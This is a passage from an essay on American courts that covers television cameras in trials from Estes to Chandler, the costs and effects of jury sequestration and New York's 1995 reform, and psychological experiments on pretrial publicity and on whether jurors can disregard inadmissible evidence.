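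Texas replied that these dangers were hypothetical. Clark answered that they had been real enough to convince the federal judiciary, Congress and all but two states to bar television from trials. That agreement is weak evidence, because many of those states had adopted the American Bar Association's canon, and the association's own inquiry had collected little besides opinions.

Stewart, writing for the four dissenters, thought television in court was "an extremely unwise policy" but found no sign that it had harmed Estes. Under Texas law, the jurors were sequestered day and night throughout the trial, and the only newspapers they received had the coverage cut out. The September hearing had dealt only with cameras and postponement, and one of Estes's own lawyers had agreed that it contained nothing about the facts of the case. Nobody had identified a witness, juror or lawyer who behaved differently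 because of the cameras. Stewart was more persuasive about the four jurors, since what they had seen was very different from a filmed confession. But he did not refute Warren's point, because television could have harmed Estes without leaving any evidence in the record.

Justice Byron White, who also dissented, called the available material "too sparse and fragmentary" to support a permanent ban and warned that the decision would discourage anyone from gathering more. Justice Harlan cast the fifth vote for the majority, and the limits of his agreement proved important. He agreed only that cameras were unconstitutional in a notorious trial like this one, and said the question should be reopened if television became an ordinary part of daily life.

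### Florida's experiment

In January 1975 a group of television stations asked the Florida Supreme Court to change its version of the ban. The court's *Petition of Post-Newsweek Stations, Florida, Inc* (1979) describes what followed. The court first agreed to let one civil and one criminal trial be televised if everyone involved consented, but it could not find such a trial even after widening the search from one judicial circuit to four. It then dropped the condition, and from July 1977 to the end of June 1978 broadcasters could cover any court in the state without the participants' consent. More than 2,750 people took part as judges, lawyers, jurors, witnesses or court staff in trials that cameras covered.

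Afterwards the court's administrators sent questionnaires to participants other than judges, and 1,349 people replied. On average they reported little or no disruption. Jurors said the cameras had not affected their concentration, though they felt slightly self-conscious. Lawyers thought the cameras made a case seem moderately more important. Jurors and witnesses were no more worried that someone would try to influence them because of television than because of newspapers. In a separate survey of circuit judges, 90 to 95% of those who answered thought the cameras had not affected how jurors, witnesses and lawyers did their duty. The judges' own conference still opposed cameras.

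The court itself called the survey "non-scientific". It measured what people thought of their own conduct, and in *Irvin v. Dowd* the Supreme Court had given little weight to that kind of assurance from jurors. The survey did not compare these trials with similar ones held without cameras or examine whether verdicts differed. Only 44% of witnesses replied, compared with 65% of jurors, although critics worried most about witnesses.

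Cameras caused problems with some witnesses during the pilot year. A prisoner called by the prosecution refused to testify because she feared reprisals from other inmates if she appeared on camera, and the judge held her in contempt. A murder victim's widow tried and failed to keep cameras away from her testimony. Judges also had to decide whether cameras could film a 16-year-old rape victim and witnesses under federal protection.

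In April 1979 the Florida Supreme Court permanently opened the state's courts to cameras, but let judges exclude them from particular people's testimony. It called the predicted effects on lawyers, judges, witnesses and jurors "but assumptions unsupported by any evidence". It reasoned that a juror willing to disobey the judge by watching the news at home could as easily read a newspaper. The rules allowed one television camera with one operator, and banned artificial lighting and filming the jury.

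### Chandler v. Florida

The test case came from the pilot year. A jury had convicted two Miami Beach police officers of burgling a well-known restaurant, after an amateur radio operator happened to record their walkie-talkie conversations during the break-in. A camera filmed the radio operator testifying for an afternoon and returned for the closing arguments. Stations broadcast 2 minutes and 55 seconds of the trial, showing only the prosecution's side. The judge refused to sequester the jurors, but told them not to follow the case in the media and suggested that they watch only national news.

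In *Chandler v. Florida* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the convictions without dissent. Chief Justice Warren Burger disliked cameras. ABTL's *Cameras in the Courtroom*, a 1983 article in a lawyers' newsletter, reports that he walked out of an American Bar Association meeting in 1979 because it was being televised. But he wrote that *Estes* had never banned cameras from every trial, since Harlan's deciding vote was limited to cases like that one. In his view, the risk of prejudicing a jury did not justify a total ban on broadcasting, just as it did not justify banning newspapers from reporting trials. A defendant could still win by showing that coverage had affected the jury or participants in that particular trial, but these officers had offered no such evidence.

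In *Chandler*, Burger accepted that the Florida data were limited and that there was little information about how defendants reacted to cameras. He did not claim that cameras were harmless, but reasoned that the states must be free to experiment because nobody had produced evidence that the mere presence of cameras always damages a trial. Under *Estes*, the lack of good evidence had counted against cameras.

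Stewart and White agreed with the result but said the Court should admit it was overruling *Estes*. Stewart noted that the restrictions on cameras had been much the same in both trials, and that the jurors in *Estes* had been kept away from television, unlike the jurors in this case. White thought the states' experience had undermined the assumptions behind the earlier decision.

The original ban on cameras rested on conjecture, and it lasted because almost every court followed it, so there were few televised trials to learn from. Florida's pilot, which began forty years after Canon 35, was possible because Harlan's vote had left room for it and because a state's highest court writes the rules for that state's courts. Smaller, quieter equipment also helped. The pilot's evidence was poor by experimental standards but better than what had supported the ban, and it exposed a problem with vulnerable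 witnesses that judges could handle case by case. The American Bar Association moved more slowly. In February 1979, its governing body rejected a proposal to permit cameras, six months after the state chief justices had voted 44 to 1 to let each state decide.

In *Cameras in the Courtroom*, Alexander (1991) later studied four televised murder cases in one Florida courthouse, using observation, interviews and exit polls of jurors. The cameras did not appear to disrupt or distort the proceedings, and the main complaint was poor sound from the single microphone allowed. Four cases in one courthouse are too few to settle whether cameras affect trials, and the study does not resolve Warren's worry that cameras may affect people in ways they don't notice.

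### State and federal courts today

By October 1980, 22 states allowed cameras in trial courts. In 2024 Newsweek reported that New York was one of only two states that did not allow trials to be broadcast. New York's restriction dates to a 1952 statute, and Donald Trump's criminal trial in Manhattan had no television coverage from inside the courtroom.

Federal courts have moved much less. Rule 53 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure still forbids photography and broadcasting in criminal cases. According to the U.S. Courts website, in 1990 the Judicial Conference, the federal courts' policymaking body, approved a test of cameras in civil cases in six district courts and two appeals courts, but adopted a general ban on broadcasting from trial courts. Roll Call's *Broadcasts of Trump federal criminal cases* (2023) reported that the conference changed its rules for some civil and bankruptcy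 cases that September but kept the criminal ban, although several dozen Democratic lawmakers had asked for broadcasts of Trump's federal trials. According to a January 2026 letter from Fix the Court, an advocacy group, judges may authorise live audio only in non-trial civil hearings without witnesses.

News organisations asked for a change to Rule 53, but a committee of the conference voted almost unanimously against it in November 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judiciary Rejects Media Bid to Allow Cameras in Criminal Trials* (2024). The concerns were mostly about witnesses. According to a memo described in Bloomberg Law's *Judiciary panel recommends no change to broadcast ban on criminal trials*, broadcasting might discourage people from testifying in cases involving sexual abuse, gangs or confidential informants, and the civil audio policy was too new to extend. Florida had faced the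 same problem with witnesses in 1978 and let judges switch the cameras off for particular ones. In Ballard Spahr's *Getting Cameras in Federal Courts Will Take More Than Logic* (2024), lawyers for the news organisations complained that the subcommittee studying the question met only twice in a year and that none of its members had significant recent experience of cameras in court.

Congress could overrule the judges. The Law Reporters' *US Senate panel Pushes to Open America's Federal Courts to Cameras* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Senate Judiciary Committee approved two bills that would allow television cameras in the Supreme Court and other federal courtrooms.

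## New York's end to compulsory sequestration

Texas kept the jurors who convicted Billie Sol Estes away from television by sequestering them day and night. In New York, jurors usually went home during the trial, but once they began to deliberate, court officers had to keep them together until they finished, in a hotel overnight if necessary. According to the court system's *Continuing Jury Reform in New York State* (2001), no other state required this in every criminal case. In 1995 the legislature let judges send jurors home in less serious cases and ordered a study of the effects.

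### Life in a sequestered jury

In January 1995 sheriff's deputies moved 12 jurors and 12 alternates into a Los Angeles hotel for the trial of O.J. Simpson, a former football star accused of murdering his ex-wife, Nicole Brown Simpson, and her friend Ronald Goldman. Judge Lance Ito sequestered the jury because the media had publicized many details of the marriage that might never become evidence. The *Los Angeles Times* reported in *Despite Perks, Sequestration Is a Gilded Cage, Jurors Say* (1995) that a dozen deputies guarded the group around the clock. They had removed the televisions, radios and telephones from the rooms and supervised every outing.

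Earlier Los Angeles juries had similar rules. In the 1993 federal trial of the police officers who beat Rodney King, marshals listened to jurors' telephone calls on a separate line and interrupted when necessary. One juror's wife could visit for an hour each Sunday, with a marshal watching. Jurors could not watch the film *Beverly Hills Cop*, in case it affected their view of the police. In another trial that year, over the beating of the truck driver Reginald Denny, guards cut every article about the case out of the jurors' newspapers. "Every day, the holes got larger and larger," the forewoman said. President Richard Nixon publicly pronounced the cult leader Charles Manson guilty while Manson's jury was still hearing the case. *Whose Trial Is It Anyway?*, in the *Los Angeles Times*, reports that bailiffs rubbed kitchen cleanser on the windows of the jurors' bus to hide the headlines.

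By 2011 the guards also had to control jurors' internet use. That year Casey Anthony stood trial in Orlando, Florida, accused of killing her two-year-old daughter, and Judge Belvin Perry brought in jurors from another county because of the local coverage. The court's spokeswoman described the arrangements in CNN's *What's life like for the men and women* (2011). Jurors could pay bills and order prescriptions on shared computers while a deputy supervised. They could watch channels such as ESPN but nothing that normally carried news, and they saw their families in private on Sunday afternoons. In the 2013 Florida murder trial of George Zimmerman, who had shot the teenager Trayvon Martin, jurors got their mobile phones back once a day to check voicemail and make calls in front of a deputy. Deputies screened and logged all calls, mail and internet use, according to News4Jax's *How did George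 Zimmerman jury spend time during sequestration* (2013), whereas the bailiffs in Sam Sheppard's trial had kept no record of calls.

Guards can't catch every breach of sequestration. Thomas Munsterman, who directed the Center for Jury Studies at the National Center for State Courts, told the *Los Angeles Times* (1995) about a sequestered jury that so resented its isolation that its members built a television antenna from a coat hanger to watch forbidden programmes.

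### What it costs

The commonly cited cost of sequestering the Anthony jury, about $360,000, was a forecast for 20 jurors over eight weeks, or about $320 per juror per day. Friedman (2011) reported it in *Cost to Fund Casey Anthony Jury Might Jeopardize Trial* two months before the trial. The county clerk, who was facing a budget cut, warned that the court might have to suspend or cancel the trial, but Judge Perry went ahead with it.

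In Simpson's case the forecast was far too low. In January 1995 the *Los Angeles Times* put the bill for a six-month trial at $518,000 or more, the cost of $85 rooms and $35 of daily meals for 24 people. The jury stayed 266 days, and the final cost was apparently nearly $3 million, according to *Jury Sequestration*, a post by Welty, a law professor at the University of North Carolina. Rooms and meals at the January rates would account for less than $800,000 of that, so most of the money must have gone to other things, probably mainly guards. Reported costs also depend on what officials count. CBS News reported that sequestering the Zimmerman jury cost about $33,000, but the sheriff's office separately spent about $320,000 on overtime, equipment and other trial expenses.

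### Effects on jurors and verdicts

Simpson's jurors found the isolation hard to bear. When the sheriff's department removed three of their deputies, 13 members of the panel at first refused to leave the hotel for court, according to a Reuter report in *The Independent*. One juror, Lionel Cryer, needed hospital treatment for high blood pressure during the trial and said that sequestration had made him "stir-crazy". The jurors deliberated for three or four hours before reaching a verdict, and Ito kept them in the hotel another night before the clerk read it out.

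Some experts blamed the isolation for the speed of the verdict. Neil Vidmar, a jury researcher at Duke University, did not see how the jurors could have evaluated both sides properly in so short a time. Munsterman instead thought the deliberations had really begun long before, because people who spend months together can sense one another's reactions to the evidence without discussing it. The jurors may also simply have agreed, and one trial isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

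Lawyers also fear that jurors who have come to dislike one another may deadlock out of stubbornness, or that an unhappy juror may give in to the majority to go home. Simpson's lawyers at first opposed sequestration partly because jurors housed and fed by the government might come to favour the prosecution. The jury acquitted Simpson, so any such effect was not decisive. Sequestration also changes who can serve, because parents of young children ask to be excused and jurors with families are more likely to drop out midway.

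Some jurors preferred sequestration. The jury that convicted the serial killer Randy Kraft in 1989 stayed in a hotel during its two weeks of deliberation, under much looser rules, and members said this was easier than going home each night and trying to act normally.

Judges rarely sequester juries. Munsterman guessed in 1995 that fewer than 100 of the roughly 150,000 jury trials held in the United States each year involved sequestration. A later study put the share at 24%, but Welty suspected that it used a very broad definition of sequestration. He could not recall any sequestered jury in North Carolina.

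### The 1995 law and the study

Compulsory sequestration cost New York about $4 million a year. In 1991 the state's highest court allowed defendants to waive it, reasoning that it was required by statute and was not part of the constitutional right to a jury. From 5 July 1995, a new law let judges, after hearing from both sides, send deliberating jurors home for up to 24 hours, or over a weekend or holiday, even if the defendant objected. The judge first had to repeat the usual warnings and tell the jurors not to resume deliberating until all twelve were back together.

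The law did not apply to class A felonies, such as murder, or to class B and C violent felonies, such as armed robbery and some gun offences. Ferdinand (1995), in *People v. Marte-Nuesi*, ruled that defendants charged with these crimes could still waive sequestration, and let a jury in a weapons case go home.

The legislature made the change temporary and required the courts' chief administrator to report on how often judges separated juries and what effect this had. In March 1997, the court system finished analyzing data from courts across the state. The rise in mistrials that some people had predicted did not happen. Judge Vincent Del Giudice, who presided over a New York murder trial in 2011, wrote that the report had also shown courts and legislators that sending juries home did not increase tampering. The new law had spared nearly 6,000 jurors a stay in a hotel.

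In *Separation and Sequestration of Deliberating Juries in Criminal Trials*, the official report on the study, Lippman called the experiment successful and put the savings at more than $1.85 million. About $1.4 million of that was for security, mostly overtime for officers guarding jurors, with another $412,000 for hotel rooms and $35,000 for meals. The old rule would have cost between $6 million and $7 million over the law's first 20 months, so the change saved only a little over a quarter of the expense. Most of the rest presumably came from the serious cases to which the change did not apply. Lippman also reported that people who could not spend nights away for family or religious reasons could now serve.

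The legislature extended the law several times. By April 1999 the law had spared more than 14,000 people a night or more in a hotel and saved nearly $3.5 million. Lippman had recommended letting judges separate juries in the excluded cases too, apart from death-penalty trials, but only "on an experimental basis". The legislature instead made the law permanent and applied it to every criminal trial from 30 May 2001. The court officers' union had worried about losing overtime, and the state won its support by guaranteeing time-and-a-half for other duties, such as escorting jurors to bus stations at night.

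### What the study could not detect

Even before New York relaxed its rule, jurors could see the news for most of a trial, because they went home every night while witnesses testified, as Sheppard's jurors did, and stayed in a hotel only for the last few days. The study therefore provides little evidence about sequestration for a whole trial, as in Simpson's case. It tested whether sequestration on the final nights mattered, and the main fear about those nights was that somebody would pressure jurors while they were deciding.

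The lack of any increase in tampering is useful but not conclusive evidence on that question. If tampering was already rare, a real rise could have been too small to notice in less than two years. More seriously, the courts could count only reported incidents, so their records could not distinguish a juror who secretly discussed the case with a spouse from one who obeyed.

Judges also chose cautiously which juries to send home. Before accepting the waiver in *Marte-Nuesi*, Judge Jo Ann Ferdinand checked that the media had not reported the case and that nobody alleged the defendant's family had approached jurors. The lack of extra trouble in cases that judges already considered safe is good evidence for letting judges decide, but much weaker evidence that juries in general don't need sequestration. Del Giudice called sequestration a practice "whose utility was shown to be inconsequential",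 which goes further than the study's evidence.

The excluded crimes matter for the same reason. A defendant facing life in prison has more motive to reach a juror, and murders attract more coverage than thefts. When the legislature extended the law to these crimes in 2001, New York had little experience of letting such juries go home during deliberations, except where the defendant had agreed to it. *People v. Pena* (2000), an armed robbery case in the Bronx, was one case where the defendants had objected. After two nights in a hotel the jury was deadlocked, and one defence lawyer could not work over the weekend because of a Jewish holiday. The World Series between the Yankees and the Mets had filled the usual hotels. Judge Troy Webber sent the jurors home because she feared that people shut in a distant hotel and forbidden to deliberate would agree on any verdict to get out.

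On Monday Judge Webber questioned each juror individually, and all said they had followed her instructions, though a juror who had broken the rules would have had good reason to say the same. The jury convicted one defendant on every count and acquitted the other. Webber took the jurors' continued deliberation as support for her view that nobody had influenced them over the weekend. Her stronger argument was that jurors in a hotel receive almost the same warnings as jurors going home, and that in both cases the judge has to assume they will obey.

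That assumption covers much more now than it did then. When the court system finished its study in March 1997, a juror at home could read a newspaper or watch the late news, but few people could look up a defendant's record in seconds, and nobody carried a smartphone. Del Giudice mentioned smartphones in his 2011 opinion only as a convenience that kept jurors in touch with home and office. New York tested its new rule just before the risk at home changed, and the law did not require another test.

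### The case for and against sequestration now

Smartphones have strengthened the argument for sequestration, because no other remedy lets a court take jurors' phones or watch how they use them. Before the Anthony trial, the ABA Journal's *Judge Plans to Sequester Out-of-County Jury for 6-8 Weeks* quoted a law professor who said that as judge he would first take the jurors' phones. Otherwise, he said, one of them would tweet about the trial or search Wikipedia and risk a mistrial.

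The other reason to sequester jurors is to prevent tampering. The Mafia boss John Gotti won acquittals in trials that prosecutors later proved were tainted by jury tampering and witness intimidation. For his 1992 trial, the judge kept the jurors' names secret and sequestered them throughout. There was no sign of tampering, and they convicted him on all 13 charges, according to U.S. Courts' *How Courts Care for Jurors in High Profile Cases* (2020). In November 2025, New York's highest court ruled that a Queens defendant who tampered with the jury during deliberations had lost his right to a jury of twelve, according to the Queens Daily Eagle's *Queens man lost right to full jury trial, top court rules* (2025). The court knew of no other such forfeiture in 342 years, but forfeitures are a poor measure of how often people approach jurors.

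Sequestration is expensive, limits who can serve, and begins only after jurors have had months to read about a notorious case. Even a short stay can put pressure on a divided jury. The National Center for State Courts advises judges to use it only in the most serious cases and for as short a time as possible. That seems right, because sequestration makes jurors miserable and nobody has measured the harm it is meant to prevent.

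Some judges use partial sequestration as a compromise, in which officers keep jurors together during the court day but let them sleep at home. Judge Anna Brown used it in Oregon for the trials over the 2016 armed occupation of a wildlife refuge. The judge in the 2021 trial of Derek Chauvin, the police officer who murdered George Floyd, used it until deliberations began and then sequestered the jury fully. Partial sequestration protects jurors from crowds, reporters and threats at the courthouse, but it doesn't stop them from looking things up at home in the evening.

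A defendant who wants more protection will struggle to show the need for it. Welty summarises four North Carolina appeals in which the state's supreme court upheld or accepted a refusal to sequester. In one, from 1988, the court relied partly on the lack of evidence that jurors had disobeyed the judge. Jurors who search privately at home seldom leave such evidence, so the defendant's protection depends on whether jurors follow the judge's instructions.

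## Experiments on telling jurors to ignore what they know

American courts presume that jurors do what the judge tells them. *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?* (Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara, 2024) reports that in 2023 appeals courts in at least six states relied on that presumption to reject appeals over evidence that jurors should not have heard. The U.S. Supreme Court makes an exception for a co-defendant's confession, which it thinks is too damaging to ignore. It has not explained why jurors would find it easier to ignore other evidence, such as a previous conviction.

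Judges do not always act on the presumption that jurors follow instructions. A Michigan court sentenced John Antonio Poole to life in prison after his lawyer failed to object to a damaging hearsay statement. An appeals court later excused the lawyer because an instruction to disregard the statement "likely would have drawn the jury's attention" to it.

Judges tell jurors not to let what they already know about a case, such as a reported confession, affect the verdict, and not to look the case up. Psychologists have tested the first instruction many times since the 1950s but have hardly tested the second.

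In the earliest experiments, in the 1950s, researchers at the University of Chicago let mock jurors in a civil case learn that the defendant had insurance. When the judge told jurors to ignore this, they awarded more money than jurors who heard it without any objection.

### How large the effect of publicity is

Most experiments on pretrial publicity follow the same plan. Researchers randomly assign people to read either news stories about a case or unrelated stories. Everyone then reads or watches the same trial and decides whether the defendant is guilty. If the people who read about the case convict more often, the stories are the likely reason.

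A meta-analysis combines the results of many such studies. Nancy Steblay and colleagues published one in 1999 and concluded that people who had seen negative publicity were more likely to find a defendant guilty. *Personal Beliefs and Public Print*, Locatelli's 2011 doctoral dissertation, describes another, which Locatelli and two colleagues carried out using 99 studies. They expressed the effect as a correlation, where 0 means publicity makes no difference and 1 means it completely determines the answer. The average was 0.32 when people gave their opinion before the trial and 0.16 when they gave it afterwards.

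The effect after a trial is small to moderate. If half of a large group of jurors had read hostile coverage and half of the group voted to convict, a correlation of 0.16 would mean that about 58% of the readers voted to convict, compared with 42% of the others. Before the trial, the figures would be 66% and 34%. Hearing the evidence therefore seems to halve the effect, although the two averages come from partly different sets of studies. A gap of 16 points could still change the verdict in a close case, because the verdict that most jurors favour at the start of deliberations is the final one in more than 90% of trials.

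Results of single studies vary widely around that average, and Locatelli calculated that it would not be unusual for one to find no effect or even a reverse effect. The effect was larger in homicide cases and when the evidence was neither very strong nor very weak. It was smaller when researchers presented the trial more realistically, which suggests that the average somewhat overstates the effect in real trials. Results did not differ significantly between students and members of the public. *The impact of pretrial publicity on perceptions of guilt*, a master's thesis at Purdue University, pooled 98 results and also found that publicity favourable to a defendant made people less likely to think the defendant guilty. The size of the effect depended on the type of crime, the medium and the delay between the publicity and the verdict, among other things.

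### Instructions, deliberation and delay

Judges have long relied on instructions, deliberation and postponement to deal with publicity. Kramer, Kerr and Carroll tested all three in *Pretrial publicity, judicial remedies, and jury bias* (1990). They recruited 617 adults from jury rolls and used 14 students to fill places in incomplete juries.

The participants first saw publicity about the defendant. Factual publicity reported previous convictions and physical evidence that the court would not admit. Emotional publicity reported a hit-and-run charge and was meant to arouse negative feelings. Some participants watched the trial straight away and others several days later. The experimenters also varied the judge's instructions, and had some participants deliberate as a jury while others decided alone.

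The instructions did not reduce the effect of either kind of publicity, and deliberation made the bias stronger. The delay reduced the effect of factual publicity but not of emotional publicity, and participants who had read about the hit-and-run were still more likely to convict several days later. Justice Clark had no such evidence when he recommended postponement in the 1966 *Sheppard* ruling, at least twenty years before the experiments.

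Other researchers have only partly confirmed that emotional and factual news stories affect jurors differently. In an English study of a real fraud case, which Locatelli describes, people watched a six-hour re-enactment. Those who remembered emotional details from the news, such as the effect on victims, were more likely to convict, while those who remembered facts, such as the sums involved, were not. However, the study could not control who remembered what. Wilson and Bornstein (1998) wrote emotional and factual stories that were about equally damaging and found no significant difference in their effects. The effect of the hit-and-run story may therefore have lasted because the story was especially damaging rather than because it was emotional.

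The evidence on short delays is also mixed. A 1986 experiment found that publicity had as much effect when people saw it a week before the trial as when they saw it immediately before. Ruva and McEvoy's *Negative and Positive Pretrial Publicity Affect Juror Memory and Decision Making* found that articles still affected verdicts when people read them five days before watching a murder trial on video. Real defendants usually wait many months for trial, much longer than the delay in any of these laboratory studies.

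### Why instructions fail, and when they help

Psychologists have two main explanations for why telling people to ignore something may fail or even backfire. One is that people who try not to think about something must keep checking whether they are thinking about it, which keeps it in mind. The other, called reactance, is that people resent being told what they may consider, so they give the forbidden information more weight. In a 1977 experiment, people strongly warned against using a piece of evidence said they wanted to use it more.

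Locatelli found this kind of backfire in a new experiment. Participants read a neutral article or one reporting a confession, a criminal record or an attempt to resist arrest, and then read the transcript of an assault trial. The strongest instruction was to ignore publicity, with a warning that it can be unreliable. Among people who had read about a confession, this instruction led to more guilty verdicts.

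Instructions seem to work better when jurors accept the reason for them. In a 1997 experiment by Saul Kassin and Samuel Sommers, mock jurors heard a recording in which the defendant confessed. Some learned that the recording was inadmissible because the police had obtained it illegally, and they used it anyway. Others learned that it was inadmissible because it was barely audible, and they voted much like people who had never heard it. The jurors could evidently set the recording aside, but did so only when they had reason to doubt it. Courts often exclude true and reliable evidence, so they cannot always give jurors a reason they would find convincing.

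To show that an instruction removes the effect of publicity, researchers must show that it changes the verdicts of people who saw the publicity more than those of people who did not. Otherwise, the instruction may just make everyone more reluctant to convict. In a 1998 experiment by Jonathan Freedman and colleagues, a warning that publicity might be unreliable reduced guilty votes overall. The effect seemed stronger among people who had read negative stories, but the difference was not statistically significant. In a 2002 study of a civil trial, the judge's warning made mock jurors less likely to hold the defendant liable even if they had seen no publicity.

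### Four ways to help jurors disregard evidence

Sandberg and colleagues tried to design something better than the standard instruction. Their participants read about a man who had shot someone in a bar fight and claimed self-defence. The account mentioned an old conviction that the jury should not have heard about, and the judge told jurors to disregard it. The researchers tested four additions:

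- The defence lawyer suggested in closing that the prosecution had raised the conviction because its case was weak.
- The judge explained that old convictions are less relevant than recent ones.
- Jurors promised at the start to disregard any inadmissible evidence.
- Jurors gave advice, also at the start, on how future jurors could disregard such evidence.

In the first study, 322 people were randomly assigned to the sixteen possible combinations of these additions. No addition had a significant effect alone, but all four together did. Sixty percent of the people who received all four voted not guilty, compared with 48% of those who received none.

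The second study compared four groups totaling 624 people. Of those who never heard about the old conviction, 43.5% voted guilty. The figure was 44.7% for people who heard about it without objection, 46.5% for people the judge told to disregard it, and 37.2% for people who also received all four additions.

These results are weaker than they first appear. Taken together, the differences among the four groups were well within what chance could produce. The difference between the full package and the standard instruction was statistically significant (p = 0.049) only on a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. On a two-tailed test p was 0.098, so a gap this large would appear about one time in ten even if the package did nothing. Sandberg and colleagues write that people who received the standard instruction were 1.47 times more likely to convict, but 1.47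 is a ratio of odds. The conviction rates differ by a factor of 1.25.

Another problem is that hearing about the old conviction barely changed the verdicts, so there was almost no bias to remove. People who received the package convicted less often than people who had never heard about the conviction. One likely reason is that the defence lawyer's remark was itself an argument for acquittal. Participants spent an average of about eight minutes on the task and did not deliberate, and the researchers included no attention checks. They call the findings early promise and say the methods are not ready for wholesale legal reform.

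The federal court for the Western District of Washington made a video to reduce jurors' implicit (unconscious) biases. *Trial by Tabloid* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the video would also reduce the effect of publicity. In the experiment, 330 students read either publicity about a murder case or unrelated articles. About nine days later, some of the students watched the video, and then all of them watched the trial. Those who had read the publicity were more likely to convict, and the video did not reduce the effect. The court had not made the video for this purpose, so a video about publicity might do better.

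### What deliberation does to publicity

Courts also expect jurors to correct one another's errors. Christine Ruva and Anthony Coy tested this in 2020 with 495 students in 96 juries of four to six people. According to Palo Alto University's *Bias in the eye of the beholder*, the students read articles and came back a week later to watch a 21-minute video of the real trial of a babysitter accused of killing a nine-month-old boy. They voted individually, deliberated for 25 minutes and voted again.

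A third of the students read that another child had died in the babysitter's care. Another third read that the boy's parents had criminal records and had seemed unconcerned about his injuries. The rest read nothing about the case. On some juries everyone had read the same kind of article, and others were split about evenly between two kinds.

The stories about the parents had the greater effect. University of South Florida's *Pretrial Publicity Hinders Prosecutors’ Ability to Prove Guilt* reports that juries made up entirely of people who had read them always voted not guilty. When such people deliberated with people who had read nothing, the bias spread, and 81% of the verdicts were not guilty. Stories against the babysitter made individual jurors more likely to vote guilty before deliberation, but afterwards those jurors no longer differed significantly from jurors who had read nothing.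 Only 38% of the juries made up entirely of people who had read these stories convicted.

Ruva and Coy suggest that discussion reminded jurors of reasonable doubt, which would explain why bias against the defendant faded and bias in the defendant's favour did not. They warn that other studies have seldom found this kind of fading. With only 16 juries of each type, a single jury could move a percentage by about six points. In the meta-analysis that Locatelli describes, deliberation had no significant overall effect on the size of the bias.

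Discussion can also confuse jurors about where they learned something. In a 2007 experiment by Ruva and two colleagues, people who had read publicity and then deliberated were more likely to misremember parts of it as trial evidence. People who worked alone to list the trial facts did not make this mistake. A juror who thinks a newspaper claim came from a witness will see no reason to apply the judge's warning to it.

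Cullen, Dilevski and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of misinformation presented during jury deliberation on juror memory*, studied false statements that jurors make about the evidence. In their second study, 339 people read the transcript of a sexual assault trial and then a deliberation in which jurors got some of the facts wrong. Errors that favoured the defence moved participants' decisions towards the defence, and participants sometimes remembered them as evidence. Some participants had first received a judge's warning that this might happen, but it affected neither their memory nor their decisions.

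### Following a real trial

Judges have often dismissed such experiments as artificial. When Timothy McVeigh, accused of the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, asked to move his trial, Judge Richard Matsch trusted his own experience more than research based on "largely simulated trials". Daftary-Kapur and Penrod (2014), in *Are Lab Studies on PTP Generalizable?*, tried to answer this objection by following a real case as it unfolded.

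The case concerned New York police officers charged after police fired 50 shots at Sean Bell's car the night before his wedding, killing him. The researchers recruited 115 people in New York, where the case had been in the news for 14 months, and 156 in Boston, where few had heard of it. The Boston participants read five or ten real articles that favoured either the prosecution or the defence. Both groups then followed the evidence online in six sessions over ten weeks.

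In Boston, 62.8% of people who had read articles favouring the prosecution voted to convict on at least one charge, compared with 40% of those who had read articles favouring the defence. In New York, the figures were 72.4% for people the researchers classed as biased towards the prosecution and 40.6% for those they classed as biased towards the defence. *Examining pretrial publicity in a shadow jury paradigm* (2014), the journal article on the study, also reports that people who had seen more coverage tended to be more biased.

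The study is good evidence that publicity can still matter after weeks of real testimony. The Boston result is stronger because the researchers decided what people read. New Yorkers chose their own news, and some may have chosen coverage that suited opinions they already held. Both gaps are between people who saw coverage favoring one side and people who saw coverage favoring the other, so they would probably be smaller if measured against people who saw no coverage.

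Two of the researchers' conclusions go further than their study design supports. They say the judge's instructions did not reduce the bias, but everyone received them, so nobody knows how large the bias would have been without them. They also argue that postponing a trial may not help, because the effect lasted 14 months in New York. But New Yorkers could read about the case throughout those months, including just before the trial.

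### Conviction rates in real trials

Jon Bruschke of California State University, Fullerton, and William Loges of Oregon State University think that the experiments exaggerate the problem. They counted the news stories about 300 federal murder trials from 1993 to 1995 and compared the verdicts. Loges gave the results in an interview with WNYC Studios:

| News stories about the case | Conviction rate |
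|---|---|
| None | 79% |
| One to five | 92% |
| Five to ten | 68% |
| Eleven or more | 81% |

Oregon State University reports that, across more than 1,100 murder and bank robbery trials, the two researchers found no statistical difference in guilty verdicts between heavily publicised trials and almost unreported ones. If publicity had a strong effect, convictions should have risen with the number of stories.

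Bruschke attributes the gap between experiments and real trials partly to forgetting. In Cal State Fullerton's *The Jury’s Still Out on the Effects of Pretrial Publicity*, he cites a 2002 study in which people read three front-page stories that named a notorious drug dealer 17 times. Two weeks later, only one person could recall the name. Real cases often take six months to two years to reach trial, while experiments use delays of days or weeks. Bruschke also argues that jurors' intense attention to the evidence in court overrides their earlier impressions.

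Forgetting a defendant's name is weak evidence that the publicity no longer matters, because a juror hears the name again on the first day of the trial and may then remember the rest. The conviction rates also have limits as evidence. Bruschke and Loges counted stories without recording whether they were hostile. Loges pointed out that well-known defendants differ from others in ways that affect verdicts, since they may have fans and can pay for better lawyers. Judges may also question jurors more carefully in publicised cases.

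The murder sample was also small for this purpose. Loges said that 70% of the trials received no coverage, which would leave about 90 trials for the other three rows of the table. Locatelli puts the share without coverage at 46%. In a row of 30 trials, a conviction rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, so the table could easily miss an effect of the size found in experiments. The set of 1,100 trials is less open to this objection but no less open to the others.

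Dennis Devine and colleagues did find an effect in a 2009 study of real trials in Indiana, which Locatelli also describes. They asked judges whether a case had received significant publicity or had lost potential jurors because of it, and asked judges and lawyers how strong the evidence was. Publicity was related to the verdict only when the evidence was of moderate strength. This fits the experiments, in which researchers often choose evenly balanced cases on purpose, and it may explain why an average over all federal murder trials shows so little effect. Bruschke calls the evidence "a little equivocal" and says the next step is to find out when publicity matters. He and Loges have also suggested that remedies which fail individually may work together, which is how judges normally use them, but few researchers have tested this.

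Many jurors believe they can ignore what they have read, and many judges believe they can make such jurors impartial, but both are typically wrong, according to Ruva's (2024) review of the research, *Pretrial Publicity's Effects on Jurors' and Judges' Decisions*.

### Whether jurors will refrain from looking

These experiments provide little evidence about whether jurors obey an order not to look for information. Researchers usually give participants the articles, so participants never have to resist searching for them. Most of the trials last minutes or hours, so participants don't spend an evening at home with a phone, curious about the defendant.

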